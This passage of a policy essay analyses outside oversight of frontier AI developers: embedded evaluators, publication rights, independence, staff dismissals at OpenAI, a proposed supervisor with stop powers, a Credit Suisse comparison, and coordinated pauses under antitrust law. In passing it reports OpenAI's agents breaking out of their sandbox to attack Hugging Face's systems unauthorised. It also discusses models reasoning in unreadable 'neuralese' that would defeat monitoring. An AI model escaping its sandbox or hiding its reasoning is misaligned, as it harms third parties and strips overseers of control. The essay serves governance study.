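Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. In November Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles he proposed for legislation.

OpenAI moved more slowly, at least in public. On 9 October it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and promised details in the following weeks, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

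### Whether the access matches the pledge

In December 2026 critics said Anthropic had granted less access than Amodei had promised. For METR, this criticism is mostly wrong. Anthropic's employees may talk to the six evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. It is fair to compare the evaluators' access with that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team, because few employees at a large company can see everything and Anthropic no longer gives all its staff the complete risk reports.

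METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. The first two exclusions are ordinary, but the third could matter for safety. Today's models mostly reason in text, and some researchers fear that developers will build models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read. That would remove one of the best ways of catching an agent that misbehaves. METR would probably notice if a finished model no longer produced readable reasoning, but it might not hear of the plan in time to object. Amodei's pledge explicitly covered the training process as well as finished models, so the critics seem to be right on this point.

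They are also right about the other evaluators. When Anthropic announced the partnership with Accenture, it described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's and being able to observe models during training. In October, its arrangements with every evaluator except METR were still at an early stage, with less access and weaker rights to publish. Amodei promised access for "a team", and taken literally, one group of six satisfies that promise. But the announcement gave the wrong impression to readers who thought the billion-dollar partnership fulfilled the pledge.

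METR has said that its report will openly describe the scope of its work and the limits on its access. This should let readers judge the arrangement without relying only on Anthropic's account.

### The right to publish

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the companies' private negotiations told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried that findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI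 denied wanting to approve the full text of reports, and said that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

By 8 October the talks with Anthropic had apparently progressed, and the terms are considerably better for METR than the reported demands. Anthropic cannot veto a publication, but it can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

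An evaluator's right to comment on redactions matters because readers cannot tell from a gap in a report what kind of information is missing. Information that a company regards as a trade secret, such as the amount of computing power behind a training run, can also be evidence about how dangerous a model is. The evaluator knows what was removed and can tell readers whether it was important. METR did this in its pilot with the four companies, stating that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. METR (2026) also published both its original review of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated version that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences, so outsiders could follow how its opinion developed.

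Formal rights do not remove the pressure on an evaluator who wants to be invited back. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings and said that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also admitted that they had considered the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This unusually honest admission is probably the best available evidence on the problem. Two nonprofits with a strong interest in exposing danger softened their presentation somewhat, even though, as far as is known, nobody had threatened them.

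This pressure comes from the company's power to end the relationship. Both companies choose their own evaluators and, because their commitments are voluntary, can presumably dismiss those evaluators too. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A fixed term would help, because an evaluator whose contract has two years left has less to fear from writing an unwelcome report. A rule that a company must publish its reasons for ending a contract early would also help.

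### Independence, money and numbers

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it does so because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on the minimum terms for independence. They wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what it finds. The number of signatories later passed 200.

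Accenture seems to fail the second of these terms. In December 2025 it and Anthropic formed a joint business group to help large companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use them. It therefore earns money when its clients trust Claude. Faculty's engineers would be reporting on a product that their colleagues sell, though this does not mean they will hide a problem. Anthropic sets a weaker condition for independence, which is that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets that condition, since its annual revenue is around $70 billion, but Faculty is much smaller and might not.

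METR avoids this problem by refusing money from AI companies and their executives, and it planned to pay for embedded evaluation itself. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The same objection applies to almost any competent evaluator, because people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have often worked at the few companies that build them, or know people there. This is a good reason to have several evaluators with different backgrounds. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but similarly warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

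There are few outside evaluators to choose from. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that employee-level access gives evaluators as many documents as an employee has, and that a team that must also design its own tests will leave many of them unread. He thought the number of evaluators should grow with the models' capabilities. John Strand, who runs another security firm, was much more enthusiastic and hoped the arrangement would become standard. Both could be right, because six people can check a specific promise, such as the date of a training run, but can't certify that nothing dangerous is happening anywhere in the company. A nonprofit that relies on outside funding would also find it hard to put similar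 teams into every frontier developer. If each developer paid into a common fund that an independent body distributed, there would be more money for evaluation without any company paying its own examiner.

An evaluator on a fixed fee has little reason to try hard, because failing to find a dangerous ability is good news for the client, and a lazy test of a dangerous model gives the same result as a careful test of a harmless one. One possible answer is to pay evaluators by how much capability they draw out of a model. Suppose two firms test the same model on the same hacking tasks. The first gets it to complete 30 percent of them, and the second, with better tools and prompts, gets it to complete 55 percent. The second firm has shown that the first underestimated the model, and it would earn more if the fee rose with the score. The result is fairly hard to fake, since others can rerun the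 successful attempts. Anthropic already does something similar when it pays outsiders to find ways past its filters.

Read literally, the open letter's ban on payments that depend on findings would rule this out. Its signatories were presumably thinking of payment for reassuring findings, but payment for alarming ones can distort the work too. An evaluator might coach the model on the test tasks, or neglect anything that doesn't earn a score, such as whether the company kept its promises. The method therefore seems suitable for testing capabilities, if the developer doesn't control the funding, but unsuitable for judging a company's conduct.

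### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who interview staff rely on them being willing to talk. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews. To prevent leaks, companies had discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work, which would make private interviews difficult.

A dispute at OpenAI had just made the issue more urgent. Around the start of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face inquiry. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason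 was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

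OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement to NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, it said they had done so more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also referred to a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' public letter had left out, but did not say what it was. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. In their letter, the three had asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, support open discussion with outside researchers, and keep its promise to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

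The public evidence does not settle who is right. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private, and an employee can both raise valid concerns and mishandle documents. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observed that OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's requests whether or not it meant to follow them, so outsiders can learn little from its agreement. He thought only actions that required a sacrifice from OpenAI could reassure the remaining staff. Those staff now know that two colleagues say they lost their jobs over contact with evaluators, and some will probably be more guarded in interviews even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

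The three researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic's arrangement with METR includes such a rule, which lets staff share anything outside the listed exceptions. A written rule also protects the company, because it can then show which part an employee broke.

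## The view that an outsider should be able to stop the work

An embedded evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company and, within limits, the public, but the work stops only if the company stops it. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends terms including continuous assessments and protection for the evaluators' independence, but even under those terms an evaluator would have to persuade the company to stop.

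Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that persuasion is not enough. They distinguish an auditor, who can only look and publish, from a supervisor, who has an employee's access, funding the company does not control, and the authority to halt a defined set of actions. They object that an audit comes after the training run. In October 2026, they could find no developer that had said who outside the company could stop any of its work. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors followed in November, but critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought even the access the agreements gave was too narrow.

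The four authors come from outside the AI industry. One, Martin McKee, works at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Three of the four disclose that they build tools for reviewing decisions, so they could gain if companies adopted their separate proposal to record every important decision. That interest is less relevant to their proposal for a supervisor.

### How the supervisor would work

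Participating developers would pay into a pooled fund, and an independent body would pay the supervisors from it, so no company could punish an unwelcome finding by withholding a fee. The body would have five to seven members, none from a company it judges. Each would serve a fixed three-year term, and only a majority of the other members could remove them. A levy on developers and large investors would fund the body itself, with no contributor supplying more than 20 percent of its budget.

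A named person inside each developer would have the power to stop the work. That person would not report to the chief executive, so the company could not dismiss them.

A supervisor would normally take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not say how long the limits should be, but long ones could let the work go ahead before the independent body decides whether to stop it. If the manager had three days, the board seven and the independent body fourteen, a decision could take 24 days. A supervisor who discovered on Monday that the monitoring for a new training run did not work could still be waiting when the run started that Friday.

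The contract also has to say what happens if a deadline passes without an answer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a weakness here in a proposed policy framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing. A supervisor's contract could instead make the work wait for an answer, but an understaffed supervisor would then delay safe work as well as dangerous work.

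At the end of this process the supervisor could stop three things:

- the start of a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- the release of a model above a stated level of capability;
- permission for autonomous agents to operate outside a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from other systems.

A short published list lets the company know in advance where the supervisor can intervene, and it keeps the supervisor out of everything else. But this list covers starting a training run and not continuing one already under way. It also leaves out most internal deployment, so a company could use a finished model to help build the next one as long as the model's agents stayed in their sandbox.

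The third item doesn't fit the case cited for it, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox without anyone's permission, so the power to refuse permission would not have helped, though the power to suspend the evaluation might have. A better list would cover continuing an activity as well as starting it, but the supervisor would then have a say over daily work.

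The independent body is a more serious weakness. The outline describes a group that judges whether companies' public statements about who controls their systems are adequate. It would not inspect models or certify safety, and it would update its judgements every six months. Yet the same body is the last step in the escalation, and only it could extend an emergency stop. People chosen to review documents twice a year could hardly decide within days whether a training run is dangerous. The design needs either a second body or a much larger one with its own technical staff.

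### Rules for using the stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues say the contract must specify what evidence justifies a stop and how long the stop lasts, but they leave most of the content of these rules open. They acknowledge that a low threshold for stopping would disrupt safe work and a high one would let dangerous work continue.

Supporters of this view also want a short emergency stop, which would avoid the 24-day wait. The supervisor could halt a run immediately, before any argument over whether the halt is justified. Only the independent body could extend the stop, so a supervisor who overreacted would delay the company by days rather than months. The company would also have a fast right of appeal.

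Every override would be recorded and published, along with the reason and the name of the person who ordered it. This rule implies that someone can proceed despite a stop, and the contract has to name that person or body. If the company's own board can override a stop, the supervisor can do little more than embarrass the company. The power to override would have to belong to someone outside the company for a stop to constrain it much.

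Someone would also review the supervisor's decisions not to act. This is probably the most valuable of the rules, because a supervisor's incentives favour doing nothing. The company complains the same day if the supervisor stops safe work, but there may be no complaint about a failure to stop dangerous work until the harm has happened.

The authors also want companies to test the stop under independent observation, since an untested one is "a claim, not a fact". A test might be an unannounced order to halt a minor training run, with observers timing how long the company takes to obey. The authors warn against scoring a supervisor by how many stops it orders, because a high number could reflect either vigilance or poor controls at the company. They prefer to count the decisions that changed after being challenged.

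### What could hold a company to a contract

The authors propose three steps. For now they ask companies only to publish who holds which powers. The contract would come next, and eventually a law. A contract could take effect sooner than a law, but a company facing a stop on years of work could withdraw from it, restructure, or move the work to another country. The authors say the contract must provide for each of these, but they don't explain how.

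Ordinary contract terms could help hold a company to its commitment. Withdrawal could require a year's notice and leave any existing stop in force. The obligations could pass to any affiliate or buyer that receives the model's weights, so a company couldn't escape them by moving the model to a new subsidiary. Enforcement is harder, because the independent body would have to sue and the training run might finish before a court ruled. The body would also struggle to prove damages, since it would have lost no money itself. The developer could put down a deposit and forfeit it if it broke the contract, though courts sometimes refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment.

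Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised each other by agreement. The clearing house through which they settled payments examined members when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. It could enforce the agreement because banks needed it to do business. AI developers have no comparable body whose membership they need. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that cloud providers, insurers, investors and customers could create an equivalent by dealing only with supervised companies.

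Cloud providers have the most direct power because they can shut off the computers used for training. A cloud contract could let the provider suspend a training cluster if the developer ignored a stop, while leaving the developer's public services running. But Google and Meta own large data centres and could train there without an outside provider's permission. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also hold stakes in developers that rent from them. Anthropic alone signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information. A provider would therefore have to enforce the stop against one of its biggest customers, possibly one it has invested in.

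An insurer could refuse to cover an unsupervised developer, or charge it more. This would work best for moderate and frequent harms, which insurers can price. But policies have limits, so an insurer has little at stake in catastrophic losses beyond them, and a very rich developer can go without cover. There is little public evidence that insurers want this role. In Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*, Simon Hughes of the insurer Cowbell Cyber said that an advanced model should "prove its structural resilience" before it enters the market, but he was supporting a legal requirement and did not announce a condition of cover.

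Large pension funds and sovereign wealth funds own shares in nearly every big company, so they would lose money if AI did widespread damage. One proposal is for these funds to publish which developers can name who is able to stop them, and to vote their shares accordingly. But the same funds profit when AI companies grow quickly, and a fund that sells its shares passes them to a buyer who may care less. Investors have more influence when a developer needs new money, because they can make supervision a condition of providing it. That works only if enough of them refuse to invest without it.

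The authors are more optimistic about customers. They expect supervised developers to win business, because a hospital or a bank can use an AI system in real decisions only as fast as it can defend those decisions. This may be true for errors in the product the customer buys. But a hospital that wants to know whether a model reads scans correctly has much less reason to ask whether the developer's next model could help someone make a weapon. A model that a company keeps for its own use has no customers. The authors accept that if buyers, insurers and owners do not act, the first developer to accept supervision will take on the burden and get nothing in return.

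### What happened at Credit Suisse

Like Amodei, Rosenbacke and colleagues take bank supervision as their model, but they emphasize how a supervisor's powers escalate. A bank supervisor starts with a question, then issues a warning, then an order, and can ultimately freeze a product, block a dividend or demand more capital. The mild steps work because the bank expects the severe ones to follow. The collapse of Credit Suisse in March 2023 is a good test of this idea because its supervisor, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), had been escalating its measures for years. The figures below come from FINMA (2023), except those in the last row, which come from the Swiss parliament's Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024). The rows are ordered roughly from mild to severe.

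| Step | Use at Credit Suisse |
|---|---|
| Inspection | 108 on-site reviews from 2018 to 2022, with 382 points requiring action, 113 of them high-risk or critical |
| Investigation | 43 preliminary investigations from 2012 |
| Formal warning | 9 reprimands |
| Criminal complaint | 16 |
| Enforcement proceedings | 11 completed against the bank and 3 against individuals |
| Binding orders | Extra capital and liquidity, changes to governance and pay, restrictions on business |
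| Withdrawing recognition that the bank offers a guarantee of proper conduct | Not used |

The case supports the criticism of evaluators who can only report. FINMA gave the bank hundreds of findings, and the Parliamentary Investigation Committee concluded that the bank's board and executives had "defied numerous interventions". But the case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the authority to stop work, because FINMA gave the bank orders and still did not fix it. FINMA maintains that it exhausted its legal powers. The committee found that FINMA's supervision was intensive but lacked impact, and regretted that FINMA never took the last step in the table. It did not find that misconduct by the authorities caused the crisis.

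One reason for the lack of impact was the burden of proof. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) explains that FINMA could intervene in the bank's strategy only if it could show that the strategy created risks the bank had not limited enough, chiefly by holding capital against them. This made it easier to act on each scandal than on the bad management behind them. Similarly, an AI supervisor that had to prove a particular model dangerous might be unable to act against a company whose whole approach to safety was careless until one of its models did something alarming.

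FINMA also weakened its own position by granting Credit Suisse an exception in 2017. It let the bank change how it valued its subsidiaries without immediately raising the capital that the change would have required. The committee found that without this relief the bank would have narrowly missed its capital requirements in 2021 and missed them by a wide margin in 2022. The exception was legal, but it hid the warning that these shortfalls would have given. A supervisor of AI would face similar requests, such as to count a safeguard as working before the company had finished testing it. Every waiver should probably expire on a fixed date and be as public as an override.

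FINMA also lacked some modest powers. It could not impose fines or regularly publish its enforcement proceedings, and it had no regime for holding senior managers personally responsible. An evaluator with the right to publish has a power that FINMA lacked. This suggests that publicity and stop authority work better together, and that a supervisor should not have to give up publicity to get stop authority.

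Adding the missing powers by law is slow. FINMA (2026) says it decided to seek them at the beginning of 2022. The Swiss Federal Council opened a public consultation in August 2026 (*Too-big-to-fail regulations*, 2026), and the law firm CMS expects the changes to take effect in early 2029 at the earliest. The parties to a contract could amend it in weeks, but only if the developer agreed to give the supervisor more power.

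The comparison with banking probably makes AI supervision look better than it is. Banks have capital ratios, standard measures of how much loss they can absorb, yet Credit Suisse failed while meeting its capital requirements. Nobody has an equally good measure of how dangerous a model is. When Credit Suisse failed, the authorities arranged a takeover within days and protected its creditors, but no similar rescue exists for a model whose weights have been stolen.

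### When the supervisor is wrong

FINMA's last big decision about Credit Suisse may have been unlawful. On 19 March 2023 it ordered the bank to write off bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. The bond contracts allowed this only after a defined event. According to the Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), that event had not occurred, because the bank still met its capital requirements and the state's emergency help had provided cash, not capital. The court also found that the order lacked a sufficient legal basis, and revoked it in October 2025. FINMA and UBS, which had taken over Credit Suisse, appealed. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* explains that the write-off stands until the Supreme Court rules. The case was still open in October 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back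 Bonuses*.

This dispute was about investors' property, but a contract with a stop clause could lead to a similar one. If the trigger is "a serious safety concern", the company's lawyers will argue that the concern was not serious. A trigger that names a test, a score and the person who runs the test leaves them less to argue about, but it will miss dangers nobody foresaw. The emergency stop could cover those, since a vaguer standard is acceptable for a short stop.

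An appeal that takes years is useless to a company whose model may be out of date within months. The contract would need a panel of experts, named in advance, who can rule on appeals within days or weeks. The stop should stay in force during an appeal, because otherwise a company could end any stop by appealing.

Someone also has to bear the cost of a mistaken stop. A supervisor that had to compensate the developer for lost weeks would hardly dare to order one, but a supervisor that never had to pay would have less reason to be careful. It would have more reason if it had to publish its decisions' rationale and its record were reviewed, but the developer would still not be compensated.

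### Loyalty, expertise and candour

A pooled fund removes the simplest way to influence a supervisor, but there are others. A supervisor may hope to work for the developer one day or, after a year in the same office, may come to see things as the developer's staff do. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, declared interests, and a waiting period before a supervisor may join the company's payroll. However, qualified people are scarce, and a long waiting period would put some of them off. A developer that can't influence its supervisor may still influence what the contract lets the supervisor do. In banking, the Swiss inquiry found that the government and parliament had given too much weight to the big banks' concerns when they wrote the rules.

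A supervisor would also depend on the company to explain what the supervisor was seeing. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July, even though they had built the system and had full access to it. An outsider would probably have needed at least as long, and would have had no reason to stop the work until then. More staff would help. FINMA had a core team of about six people for each of the two large banks, but used about 40 people to supervise both banks when specialists are included.

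The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter on independence, asks each company to embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. Those disagreements are useful to readers when evaluators only publish, but if evaluators can also stop the work, the contract has to specify whose view prevails. If any one of them can order a stop, the most cautious evaluator decides whether work continues, and if all must agree, the most lenient one does. A reasonable compromise would let any of them order a short emergency stop and require a majority to extend it.

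Giving evaluators the authority to stop work could also make staff less frank with them. An engineer who would mention a doubt to an evaluator whose report is due in three months may not mention it to one who could halt the project that afternoon. Aviation deals with a similar problem by separating accident investigators from the regulator that can ground an airline. AI companies could likewise keep embedded evaluators who interview staff and publish their findings, and give someone else the authority to stop work based on those findings. This would only reduce the problem, because engineers would still know who acts on the findings.

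### A stop that binds one company

If only one developer accepts a supervisor, a stop delays that developer while its rivals continue. Anthropic gave much the same reason for withdrawing its pledge to pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this point and propose that the stops on training and release take effect only once a set number of developers have signed.

A developer does not seem to need to wait for its competitors before giving an outsider the power to order an emergency stop. It would lose very little ground to them in a three-day halt, even if the supervisor was wrong, and the halt might be enough to contain agents that have started to attack another company's systems. A stop that lasts for months is a much larger concession, and a company is unlikely to agree to it unless its competitors do the same.

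## The view that competitors should pause together

Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes this statement from a mid-2026 essay by the company's institute. In that essay, the institute argued that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in front.

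### Two companies and one bad test result

Suppose that two companies, Alpha and Beta, have each trained a model that fails the same dangerous-capability test. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the market is worth 10 units, and the companies share it equally if both continue or both pause. If only one continues, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each company that continues also reduces each company's expected payoff by 2 units, through harms such as accidents, lawsuits and a public backlash against the industry.

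| Invented payoffs | Beta continues | Beta pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha continues** | Alpha 1, Beta 1 | Alpha 6, Beta 0 |
| **Alpha pauses** | Alpha 0, Beta 6 | Alpha 5, Beta 5 |

Alpha earns one unit more by continuing, whatever Beta does, and the same is true for Beta. So both continue and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 5 each by both pausing. A lone pause halves the expected harm. But if Beta continues, Alpha avoids only 2 units of harm by pausing and loses 3 units of business.

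Now suppose the companies can sign a contract to pause that takes effect only when both have signed. If Alpha signs and Beta doesn't, both continue and earn 1 each, as they would have without the contract. If both sign and keep their word, they earn 5 each. Alpha therefore loses nothing by signing first, which removes the usual reason for waiting.

The contract needs verification because a company could still sign it and then cheat. Suppose the pause lasts ten weeks and the payoffs build up evenly over that time. Alpha secretly keeps training, and Beta finds out after two weeks and restarts. Alpha's payoff builds at a rate of 6 for two weeks and 1 for the other eight, an average of 2, compared with 5 if it had paused honestly. Alpha gains by cheating only if it can hide it for more than eight of the ten weeks. This example is probably too optimistic about verification, since a company that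 trains in secret for two weeks keeps whatever it learned.

The companies also need a duty to notify each other, because Beta can't respond to a danger that only Alpha has discovered. Without a contract, Alpha would be foolish to tell Beta, because the news might only show Beta what its own next model could do. Telling Beta raises both companies' payoffs from 1 to 5 if the contract works.

If more than two companies are involved, someone has to decide how many must sign before a pause takes effect. Any one frontier developer can block the pause if all of them must sign, but if only a few must, those few may stop while serious competitors carry on. The number of companies is also a crude measure, since one large developer matters more than several small ones. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only after it was ratified by at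 least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. A pause agreement could similarly require its signatories to account for a minimum share of the computing power used for frontier training.

None of this helps if a company would rather race than pause. Suppose Alpha is far enough ahead to expect 8 of the 10 units even if both companies continue, and believes each company causes 1 unit of harm rather than 2. It then expects 6 units from racing, which is 8 minus the 2 units of harm. If a pause would let Beta catch up, Alpha expects only 5 from pausing, so it won't sign. Companies that disagree about the danger may therefore need a law more than a contract.

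### The five steps of Coordinated Pausing

The most detailed scheme for a joint pause is still *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI. It has five steps:

1. The developers, or outsiders working for them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, and stops developing and deploying similar models. It also restricts access to similar models that are already in use and publishes no related research.
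3. The other developers receive notice and pause their own similar models and related publications.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and puts controls in place. A third party should probably oversee this.
5. The companies resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which may be more demanding than the test that started the pause.

Participants would also have to keep the weights of their frontier models private, because a developer can't restrict access to a model whose weights anyone can download.

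The third step makes this a joint pause, but it depends on which models count as "similar", a term Alaga and Schuett leave undefined. They suggest comparing models by architecture, size, training data or computing power. But two models can differ in all of these and still give equally good advice on making a weapon. It seems better to test each rival's model for the capability that caused the alarm and pause only those that have it or would soon acquire it with more training.

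The fourth step assumes that companies can work on safety without making their models more capable. Often they can't, because some techniques that make a model behave better also make it more useful. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause, and capping any gain in capability.

### Four ways to arrange it

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause.

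| Version | Who gives notice | Who enforces the pause | Who allows a restart | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers, by publishing test results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself | Honest publication and lasting public attention |
| Agreement | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties, with an independent arbitrator for disputes | The developers together | Willing signatories and penalties larger than the gain from cheating |
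| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor, using its access to the models | The auditor | Objective tests, an auditor that all trust, and the main competitors' participation |
| Law | The regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | A statute with workable definitions and a regulator willing to use it |

They would accept the voluntary version only as a stopgap, and in the long run they wanted a law. They thought the shared auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable. An auditor applies the same tests to every company and can pass on a warning without the companies having to talk to each other.

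In a variation on the agreement, each developer would promise an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to report failed tests and to pause when the Forum passed on another member's report. This promise would be a condition of membership. The companies would have no contract with each other, but a company that disliked a pause could leave the Forum.

The survey behind the scheme gives it only limited support. Of the 51 experts surveyed, 93 percent favoured pausing and 98 percent thought laboratories should test for dangerous capabilities, but the statement about pausing didn't say whether a company should stop because of a result in another company's model. The experts were less supportive of laboratories inspecting one another, which averaged 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, among the lowest scores in the survey. That is a reason to prefer an auditor to mutual inspection.

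A critic of the scheme doubted that there would ever be a single auditor. Auditing is profitable, so new firms would enter the market, and developers would choose a credible one that was lenient enough to approve their work. The auditors might then compete by lowering their standards. An auditor that ordered a pause could also face a lawsuit over the developer's lost profits. The critic expected companies to quietly drop any contract between them, and pointed out that a company might supply a dangerous model to a few large clients without the public or its rivals knowing.

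The critic seems to have been right about the number of auditors. By late 2026 Anthropic was using several evaluators, and OpenAI had signed with four. Alaga and Schuett had proposed a version for this case, in which everyone pauses if a model fails any auditor's test. But that gives a company that has fallen behind a reason to look for an auditor who will report a failure. A company that is ahead might also use a false alarm to hold its rivals back. A second auditor could repeat the test within days, which would make both tactics harder, but a model that is hard to test honestly would also be hard to retest.

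An auditor must also check that the model it tested is the one the company uses. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders evaluated differed from the version OpenAI released. One remedy is to compute a hash of the tested model's weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters them, and have the company's computing provider confirm that it matches the hash of the model in use. Developers update their models constantly, so the auditor would have to repeat at least some tests after each change.

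### Why a joint pause may be illegal

American competition law may forbid the versions of the scheme most likely to work. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", which means the companies can't defend them by arguing that they had good reasons. Agreements to limit output are one such kind, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

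Felstead assessed the risk for each of Alaga and Schuett's versions. A company that pauses on its own is fairly safe, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. A formal contract to pause is the riskiest. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. A statute requiring the pause would remove most of the risk, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

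A joint pause works better when companies commit themselves, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating, but all of these measures help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A start condition has the same drawback, even if companies sign separate pledges that each take effect once enough others have signed. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found an unlawful conspiracy among film distributors who had each accepted the same proposal, knowing that the others had received it too.

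Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that starts only after a failed test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But to find out, a company's lawyers would have to recommend years of litigation and the risk of triple damages.

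Other specialists are less worried. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end. He thinks the law protects them as "ancillary restraints", limits that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies have mostly harmed themselves by talking about slowing down. In his view, if they had announced joint work on safety protocols, delayed releases would have been a side effect.

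Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly distinguishes a promise to slow down collectively from an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Its advice is sensible for a company that wants to avoid litigation. But if each company sets its own timetable, there is no joint pause, and Alpha and Beta are back in the situation shown in the first table.

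Competitors that cooperate on safety can also break competition law by agreeing to limit how much they do. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than emissions rules required. AI developers that agree on common safeguards should therefore leave any company free to exceed them.

### What the government has offered so far

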